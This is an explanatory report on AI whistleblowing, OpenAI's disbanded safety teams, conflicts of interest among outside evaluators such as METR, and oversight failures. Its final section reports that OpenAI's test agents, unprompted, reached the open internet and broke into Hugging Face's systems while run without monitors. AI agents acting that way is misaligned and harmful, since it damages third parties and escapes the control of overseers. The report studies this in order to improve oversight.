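On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

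1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will help set up a way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, with anonymity that staff can verify.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
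4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was then at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed under their own names. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Nanda was the only named signatory still working at a frontier AI company. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

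The letter is a request for rules and describes no incident at any company. Some readers wanted more, and the journalist Casey Newton headlined a newsletter piece *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI, a judgement nobody could check against a record. The signatories said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more, which is plausible because OpenAI had released people only from the ban on criticism. The lack of detail makes the letter poor evidence of what had gone wrong, though it is good evidence of how some staff felt.

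OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous staff hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, The Decoder reported. Neither met the second principle, because a company hotline doesn't by itself take a concern to a regulator or an independent organisation, and Altman sat on the committee. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he thought staff might still be afraid to disclose anything because the company could fire or sue them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

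Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI that year illustrates the fear. According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about what he considered terrible security at the company and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He said that OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later dismissed him for leaking information, though in his view everything he shared was already public. This is only his side, and OpenAI had not replied more than a week after he told it. If his account is accurate, even reporting a concern to the company's own board was risky for an employee.

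The main objection to the letter is that its fourth principle would let one employee decide that a risk is serious, that the internal process has failed and that the public needs to see a confidential document. The employee could be wrong on all three points, and nobody can withdraw a document once it is public. It might contain a training method that a rival could copy or a way around a safeguard. Companies might also respond by telling their safety staff less, which would make the staff worse at their jobs.

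The signatories anticipated some of this. They wrote that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. They wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public only until then. A company could therefore greatly reduce the risk of leaks by building the process described in the second principle.

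Their answer is incomplete, because the letter doesn't say who judges whether a process is adequate or has failed. In a dispute, the employee would decide that before publishing, and the company would decide it again before dismissing them. An independent body would be a better judge than either. The objection is a good reason to be careful with the fourth principle, but it doesn't apply to the first, because a company can allow criticism based on public information without exposing secrets.

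### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but it raised money from investors, and SEC rules prohibit agreements that discourage people from reporting to the agency. The Washington Post (2024) obtained a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair that referred to a formal complaint by one or more anonymous whistleblowers.

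Their lawyers listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the agreements broke the law.
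- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The second allegation is in some ways more serious than the equity threat. An employee who cannot speak to the press can still alert a regulator, who can demand documents and keep the employee's name secret. But if employees need the company's permission to contact a regulator, they have to reveal that they plan to report it. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights.

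Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also had a copy of the letter, and on 1 August he sent Altman three questions. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and a list of any SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A total of zero might mean that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

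According to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told the Post that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its staff agreements. That reply addressed the first allegation but not those about the consent rule and lost rewards. The SEC responded to the whistleblowers but did not confirm an investigation. The complaint remains confidential, so the four violations are still allegations by anonymous people and their lawyers, though reading the contracts would quickly prove or disprove them.

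### Where the companies stand in 2026

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in its severance agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that it was removing them, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's staff had less to lose by refusing to sign, but it was just as hard for outsiders to tell whether those who signed were speaking freely. Both companies have now publicly renounced the routine use of such clauses, though OpenAI makes an exception for mutual agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made a similar public promise.

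Companies have been slower to publish their whistleblowing policies, which tell staff how to report a concern and what protection they will get. OpenAI became the first frontier developer to do so in October 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered AI safety only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. It did not cover an employee's concern that a release was dangerous if the release broke none of these rules. OpenAI has since revised the policy and now handles AI safety concerns under a separate procedure from misconduct. On its web page about the policy, OpenAI also states that staff have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC, which answers part of the 2024 complaint.

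Anthropic took longer to publish a whistleblowing policy. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that the company had no public policy but planned to share more soon. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports insiders at AI companies, Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Such a policy may not help an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak.

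Other developers disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of the companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral also had no public policy when AIWI and its allies published their *Call on AI Companies* in 2025. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

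AIWI regards publishing these policies as a first step. It also wants evidence that the reporting systems work and that staff can trust them. A policy that forbids retaliation doesn't show how many people have used the system, what the company did about their reports or whether they kept their jobs. Companies could publish yearly totals for all three without naming anyone, although in a small safety team even a total might identify someone.

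Staff also remain under confidentiality agreements, and the company usually decides first whether someone has broken one. In October 2026, three safety researchers criticised OpenAI on X, days after it dismissed them. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

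## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

After Superalignment, OpenAI closed two more teams without a public dispute. AGI Readiness, which advised the company on preparing for very capable AI systems, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned on friendly terms. Mission Alignment took over some of AGI Readiness's projects and lasted until early 2026. OpenAI moved staff from both teams to other jobs. Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety, but neither of these teams' leaders did, so outsiders had to work out whether OpenAI had cut the work or only reorganized it.

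### Why Brundage left

Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years. His teams had started its external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first system cards. AGI Readiness also studied questions that went beyond any one model. Rosie Campbell testified at the Musk trial that the team worried about a few companies gaining disproportionate power, The Mendocino Voice reported.

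In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. He wanted time for research he thought would have more impact outside the industry. He also wanted to be less biased and for others to see him that way. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

His complaint about publishing was mild. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but he said "for me the constraints have become too much". He didn't name a paper that OpenAI had blocked. His account gives some support to Kokotajlo's claim of a chilling effect, though he didn't mention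 the communications and lobbying staff whom Kokotajlo blamed.

His judgement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either, drew the most attention. By "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. He set no threshold, so nobody could later show that OpenAI had reached it. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute his judgement, and he left open the separate question of whether the company was on track to be ready in time. He had worked inside OpenAI but had no similar access to its rivals, so his view of them is an informed opinion.

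Press coverage was more negative than Brundage's post. In October, Fortune (2024) discussed his exit alongside another former researcher's copyright allegations and wrote that both raised serious questions about OpenAI's culture and direction. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, went further in The Obsolete Newsletter. He took the remark about constraints to mean that OpenAI had been too strict about what Brundage published, and quoted a commenter who inferred that the executives had stopped listening to Brundage's advice.

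Lovely also suggested that a frustrated safety researcher might leave politely because public criticism, though it puts pressure on a company, discourages other safety-minded people from working there. That is a loss if the company's leaders are still open to persuasion. The theory is plausible, since Brundage encouraged people to join OpenAI. But a contented person would have written much the same post, so readers can't tell from its friendly tone whether he was frustrated or content.

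There are more concrete reasons to read the post with care. Brundage thanked Altman and Kwon, among others, for their input on earlier versions, and people tend to soften criticism when its subject reads the draft. OpenAI had also offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and had promised not to review the resulting work before publication. He hadn't yet accepted, because he thought the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. To his credit, he disclosed all of this himself.

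In his farewell message to staff, which Lovely reproduced, he wrote that colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone so willing to raise concerns. He took this to mean that they thought speaking up was risky, and told them that people almost always overestimate the risk. He may have been right about his own case, but as a senior adviser to the board he had less to fear than a junior researcher.

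### Where the AGI Readiness work went

OpenAI moved the economic research group, recently part of AGI Readiness, to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread the remaining staff among other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, to transfer some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team.

Some of the work probably stopped. Campbell was only one member of the team, but she had done policy research that included tests for dangerous capabilities and the governance of AI agents, and she wanted to continue it. She resigned later in 2024 and told colleagues that she could not see a place for herself at OpenAI to do that kind of research. Brundage later founded an institute that works on verifying AI companies' safety claims, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

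### The end of Mission Alignment

Altman announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". The column's writer disclosed having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed the closure, so the writer's possible bias matters little here.

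A spokesperson described Mission Alignment as a support function that had helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale*, the company said the work would continue across the organisation and such changes were normal in a fast-moving business. It didn't specify which teams the staff had joined.

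Achiam wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a piece for OpenAI's policy newsletter, that he would study how the world will change in response to AI. He named one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked at the US national laboratories. He described himself as "most recently" head of Mission Alignment but did not mention that the team had closed.

He stayed in the new job for about five months. In early July he announced he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month, after nearly nine years. He gave no specific reason and said he had thought about leaving for a long time. He suggested that he could also pursue the mission from outside a leading laboratory, now that the whole world knew how much AI could do. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among a spate of departures from the company's safety and alignment teams. Reporters disagreed about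 what his team had done, which affects whether he belongs on that list.

### A safety team or a communications team

Panda (2026) wrote in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that OpenAI had formed the Mission Alignment team to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. She wrote that the team was the second "core safety-focused unit" the company had disbanded, after Superalignment. Tom's Hardware Italia described the team's role as communicating the company's mission. Data Phoenix reported that the team both explained the mission and checked that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with it.

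The Mission Alignment team's name probably caused some of the confusion. Superalignment had worked on aligning models, but "mission alignment" can also mean keeping a company faithful to its stated purpose, which requires no work on models.

Once OpenAI had closed the team, it had an obvious reason to play down the team's importance, so its descriptions from before the closure are better evidence. One appears in *Event Replay* (2025), the record of a public discussion the previous October, which includes a biography of Achiam. It describes his job as supporting the company "in defining and evangelizing the mission". At the event, Achiam talked about helping charities work out how to use AI, including through a "1,000 Nonprofit Jam" held in many cities. Neither the job described in the biography nor the work with charities is technical alignment research.

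But the team did more than public relations, and the spokesperson's description left out most of its other work. Altman's original announcement made Achiam responsible for keeping OpenAI's internal culture and operations in line with its mission, according to Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI*. The team also inherited policy projects from AGI Readiness. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), recorded after the closure, Achiam said he had worked on international security and new classes of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss.

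A more serious version of the story appeared in the Chinese business outlet Yicai when Achiam resigned. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) claimed that the February change had taken away his power to review new products before release, and that OpenAI had moved safety staff from an independent team into its business lines. The report gives no source for either claim. At the October event, Achiam and Kwon had said that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board had final authority over releases, and neither mentioned a review power for Mission Alignment. Achiam may have had an informal say that OpenAI never described in public, but there is no good evidence that he could stop a launch.

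The evidence fits something between Panda's account and the spokesperson's, though closer to the spokesperson's. In Panda's account, OpenAI lost a second group of people who made its models safer, less than two years after the first, while in the spokesperson's it lost some people who explained its purpose, and the risk from its models barely changed. OpenAI gave up a small team with a broad brief to ask whether the company was serving its mission. That matters for how the company governs itself, but it's poor evidence of a cut to technical safety research.

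### How to tell a reorganisation from a cut

A company can truthfully announce that nobody lost a job and that the work continues, even when most of it has stopped. Suppose it moves a ten-person safety team into its product groups. A year later, six spend half their time on their earlier research and the other four spend none. The company still employs all ten, but the effort has fallen from ten full-time researchers to the equivalent of three.

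To detect this, an outsider would need to know how many people did the work before and after, what budget and compute they had, what authority they held over releases, and which projects continued. OpenAI has disclosed only part of this information for either team.

| | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount before | Not disclosed | Six or seven |
| People on the same work afterwards | Economic research moved as a group; the rest is unknown | Achiam and Pruet did related work; the other posts are unknown |
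| Budget and compute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Authority over releases | Brundage advised executives and the board | No documented power to stop a release |
| Projects that continued | Economic research; some others passed to Mission Alignment | OpenAI said the work would continue but named no projects |

The projects that OpenAI moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment in late 2024 are the hardest to trace. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment little more than a year later. Each change could have been a sensible reorganisation, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the projects continued through both.

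Brundage mentioned one piece of work that outsiders could look for, a paper on the "levels of AI" framework that he hoped to publish with OpenAI. Outsiders can check named projects with expected results more easily than an assurance that work continues. When a company closes a team, it could list the team's main projects and a new owner for each while revealing very little to its rivals.

Lovely reported that OpenAI grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in roughly the period when, by Kokotajlo's estimate in Fortune (2024), its AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16. On those figures, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 4 percent to about 1 percent, a much steeper drop than the fall in headcount. The percentages are rough because the dates don't match exactly.

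### Separate or distributed safety staff

The best argument for spreading safety staff across product teams is that they can change a design while it is still easy to change. Suppose a product team is deciding whether its coding agent may delete files without asking. A safety researcher on the team can object at the first design meeting. A separate safety team might find the problem a week before launch, when fixing it would mean a delay and a dispute. Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in 2024 when they responded to Leike by calling for tight feedback loops. When safety has a separate team, other employees may also treat it as someone else's job. Brundage encouraged people in research and product roles to use their influence to make the company's work safer, which assumes that safety shouldn't be left to specialists alone.

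A separate team protects people who have to deliver unwelcome news. An embedded researcher may report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch, and may learn to raise only minor objections. The head of a separate team can take serious objections to the chief executive or the board. This matters at OpenAI, where McCauley testified that directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. The board committee can stop a dangerous release only if someone tells it about the danger. Brundage's job included advising the board directly, and OpenAI has not identified anyone who took over that duty.

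Separate teams can also work on problems that no product manager needs to solve this year. Brundage doubted that commercial incentives would be enough for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread across society, or unlikely but catastrophic. He was arguing for regulation, but the point applies inside a company too. For example, no product team has an obvious reason to fund research on whether AI will give a few firms too much power.

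The case for spreading safety researchers across product teams is therefore good when the work is testing and securing products, but weak for most of what AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment did. Those teams studied questions about the whole company and its effect on the world, and a researcher who moves to a product team will probably have little time for such questions. A company could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by placing safety researchers in product teams but having a safety chief outside those teams set their pay, assign their compute and hear their objections.

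OpenAI has continued to distribute safety work among other teams. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, recorded concerns that the change would dilute oversight. Preparedness dealt with the dangers of particular models, so moving its staff closer to the people who build them makes more sense than it did for Brundage's team. But losing independence is also more dangerous here, because a missed warning could lead to the release of a dangerous model. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know who can now delay a release over a catastrophic risk, and whether that person's pay depends on the release going ahead.

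## Researchers who move between companies and outside evaluators

Several researchers who left OpenAI's safety teams went to work for a rival, or for an organisation that reviews OpenAI's models. People also move from outside groups into the companies. The field is so small that a reviewer often knows the people under review. That helps the reviewer understand their work, but it also gives outsiders a reason to doubt the reviewer's conclusions.

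| Researcher | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | August 2024 |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI | After July 2025 |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI | After July 2025 |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR | Left OpenAI in September 2025 |
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | Anthropic | January 2026 |
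| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | METR | By September 2026 |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR | By September 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | METR | Autumn 2026 |

### Moves between developers

Leike announced his move to Anthropic on 28 May 2024, eleven days after he accused OpenAI of putting products before safety. He wrote on X that he wanted to continue "the superalignment mission", and his new team took on much of his OpenAI team's agenda, including the automation of alignment research. Continuing the same research at a competitor is consistent with his complaint about OpenAI.

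Schulman gave different reasons that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he said explicitly that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. Anyone who reads his move as criticism of OpenAI's safety record has to assume that he said this out of politeness. He left Anthropic after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati had founded.

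In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each hired a senior safety researcher from the other. Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic. OpenAI hired Scandinaro to run its Preparedness team, which it dissolved six months later. Outsiders can't infer from either move which company is safer. A researcher may choose the company with the worse record because it has more to fix or because it offers a bigger job.

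Figures on overall staff movement favour Anthropic, but they don't separate out safety staff. A 2025 talent report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used the firm's own database of career histories to estimate that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic was the younger company and its value was rising fast, so money could explain much of the gap. Kokotajlo did estimate how many AGI safety staff OpenAI lost, but Goldman's article reporting the estimate doesn't show how many of them went to a competitor.

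### Moves into and between outside groups

Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI from outside safety organisations. Korbak had worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Balesni at Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour. While there, in July 2025, they were the lead authors on a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. At OpenAI, Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. OpenAI has since dismissed both men.

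Greenblatt moved from Redwood to METR, both outside evaluators. He was Redwood's chief scientist when METR contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the company by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), published on Redwood's website on 27 August, summarised the findings. METR had hired him by the time The Wall Street Journal covered the dismissals in October.

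Greenblatt's case shows that a reviewer's ties can also work against the company under review. He had publicly urged an investigation before he took part in one, and Redwood advises two of OpenAI's competitors. Neither fact shows that he treated OpenAI unfairly, but a reviewer's hostility toward a company is a reason for concern, just as friendliness is.

### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

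Cunningham was an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, which the company moved from AGI Readiness to its chief economist in 2024. While there, he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff biography, *Tom Cunningham*. He left in September 2025.

That December, Wired cited four anonymous sources in reporting that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the team. They also described a parting message in which Cunningham told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment.

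OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson told Wired that the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that the company had widened the team's scope since hiring a chief economist. Jason Kwon had already written in an internal message after Cunningham left that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was not just a research institution and should also "build the solutions" to the problems it raised.

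Kwon's message is more revealing than the spokesperson's statement. Kwon doesn't admit in it that OpenAI held back any findings, but a university economist would not expect to have to solve unemployment before publishing a paper on it. If managers applied Kwon's standard strictly, they could delay an unwelcome result for a long time without calling it wrong.

The evidence for a real dispute about the team's purpose is fairly good, because four people described it and Kwon felt he had to respond. The evidence that OpenAI suppressed particular results is much weaker. Wired did not identify a study that OpenAI had blocked, although eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) described the allegation as censorship. Cunningham had direct access and gave up his job, but outsiders know his complaint only through other people. Kokotajlo and Brundage had both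 described pressure on what OpenAI's researchers could publish, which makes a similar problem in economics more plausible. A list of the studies the team had finished but not released would help settle the matter.

Cunningham now works at METR on ways to measure AI capabilities and on models of how AI might speed up its own development. A sceptical reader could suspect him of a grudge against OpenAI or of loyalty to his old colleagues. METR could remove both suspicions by keeping him off its reviews of OpenAI, but then it couldn't use what he knows about the company.

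### What movement does to trust

A former employee knows which records a company keeps and who can produce them. For example, someone who used to run a safety test can ask for the runs the team threw away, where a stranger might ask only for the results. Researchers who change jobs also take methods with them, so companies come to test their models in similar ways and outsiders can compare the results more easily.

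Researchers who change jobs can also put pressure on employers to be careful. If safety researchers leave a careless developer for a careful one, the careless developer loses skilled people and finds it harder to replace them. This works only if researchers can tell which developers are careful. One drawback is that the most worried staff gather at the company that needs them least.

The conflicts of interest come from friendships, job prospects and shares. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and has written about her own ties. In 2021 she pledged to donate 80 percent of her OpenAI equity. She wrote in a forum comment that she later sold all of it to limit any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her give the equity away. An evaluator's staff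 can therefore be stuck with a financial interest in a company they review.

She had also signed OpenAI's exit agreement, with its ban on criticism. OpenAI later emailed her that it would release her from the ban, but the agreement required both sides to sign any change, so she was unsure whether the email was legally binding. She said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, but the agreement had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that developers would trust her with confidential information.

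Barnes thought that companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism than the exit agreements did. A developer can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Outsiders would find any of this very hard to detect, because companies don't have to record such decisions.

An evaluator's hope of working at a developer such as Anthropic is harder to disclose than a past job there, because it doesn't appear in her biography. US law deals with a similar problem in accounting. A firm may not audit a public company if one of that company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. AI evaluators could adopt a waiting period too, though it would make their jobs less attractive to people who also have offers from developers.

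### Where METR's money comes from

METR is funded mainly by donations. It does not accept money from AI companies, nor gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR names its supporters, who include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute has also given it money, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to its *Updates*.

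METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. Developers let it use their models for free, and METR estimated that its investigation of the Hugging Face breach alone used about $400,000 of processing at OpenAI's list prices. METR could have paid that bill, which was less than 1 percent of the sum it had just raised. But it could not have bought the logs or the internal models anywhere else, and OpenAI decides whether METR gets to see them again.

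The ban on donations from employees doesn't cover investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A donor who owns part of a developer has a stake in its reputation, even if he funds safety research because he is worried about AI.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, as it explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. A paid evaluator can grow without waiting for donors, but it loses income if a dissatisfied client leaves. METR avoids that pressure,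 so its arrangement is better for credibility as long as donors keep funding it.

### The dispute over METR's independence

The argument became more public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed METR as a suitable outside evaluator for his company. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported criticism of METR's closeness to the industry and named David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, in connection with it. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* traced ties through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that spends heavily on AI safety. Several of METR's funders belong to the movement, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of its leading figures. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded.

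Shared friends and donors make METR and Anthropic more likely to start from the same assumptions, for example about which dangers matter most. A reviewer who shares a company's assumptions is less likely to question them, though these ties don't prove that METR goes easy on Anthropic. METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, and many have adopted policies based on an approach it helped to design. When it reviews how well such a policy works, it is partly evaluating its own work.

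Outsiders cannot examine all of these ties. METR's confidentiality policy covers its funding and its relationships with developers, as well as the secrets developers share with it. The policy has six levels, ranging from public to known only to a few staff. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments, so readers depend on its judgement of what counts as a conflict.

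METR's defenders reply that few people have the skills for this work and that most of those who do have worked at a developer. Barnes argues that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies on its *Careers* page. Barnes told Business Insider that it has still struggled to find enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

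The shortage is a good reason to hire former employees of developers, but it doesn't explain why outside evaluators see so little. Barnes wrote in another comment that companies' willingness to share access and information held evaluations back more than METR's capacity or expertise did. She rejected the idea that Anthropic would love more outside oversight if someone competent were available. METR is also no longer the only choice. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November 2026.

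METR's published work, which includes criticism of Anthropic, is better evidence of its independence than its staff list. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on AI systems that automate AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). A survey of how people used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk, METR found, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

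Former colleagues and free access did not stop METR from publicly telling a developer that its argument fails. But one harsh review can't rule out milder treatment elsewhere, especially since METR has admitted to dropping some unflattering claims. METR could make its other verdicts easier to trust by listing in each report which reviewers used to work for the developer, when they left and whether they still own any of its shares.

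## The Hugging Face breach: staff warnings, company report and outside investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI published a long account of the breach in August and let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. But OpenAI limited what the researchers could investigate and could remove material from their report. In September, a newspaper reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach.

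### The warnings inside OpenAI

The two employees wrote in emails that they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the company had to test as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September, in a story that DT Next also ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

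The Times's reporters saw the messages, so this part of the story doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The evidence that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards is weaker, because it comes from workers who spoke anonymously. The headline's word "ignored" is not quite right, because the executives replied, though by this account they put the release schedule first.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. But these employees had already reached top executives, so they did not lack a way to report their concerns.

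The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the breach, but OpenAI later gave some evidence that it might have helped. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company's August report acknowledged running the models without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. Constantin reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that in late October the company said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A replay is an easy test because the engineers already know what the monitors should find, and the figure doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms. Even so, the employees seem to have identified a real weakness.

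### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI's technical staff had also seen warning signs. By 26 May, models under test had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software repository, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and approved a restart on 7 July, the day the tests that led to the attack began.

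Outsiders knew none of this when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI first disclosed its role on 21 July, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, a press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. OpenAI gave more detail at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August and released its full report on 26 August.

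In the report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) was blunter, writing in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

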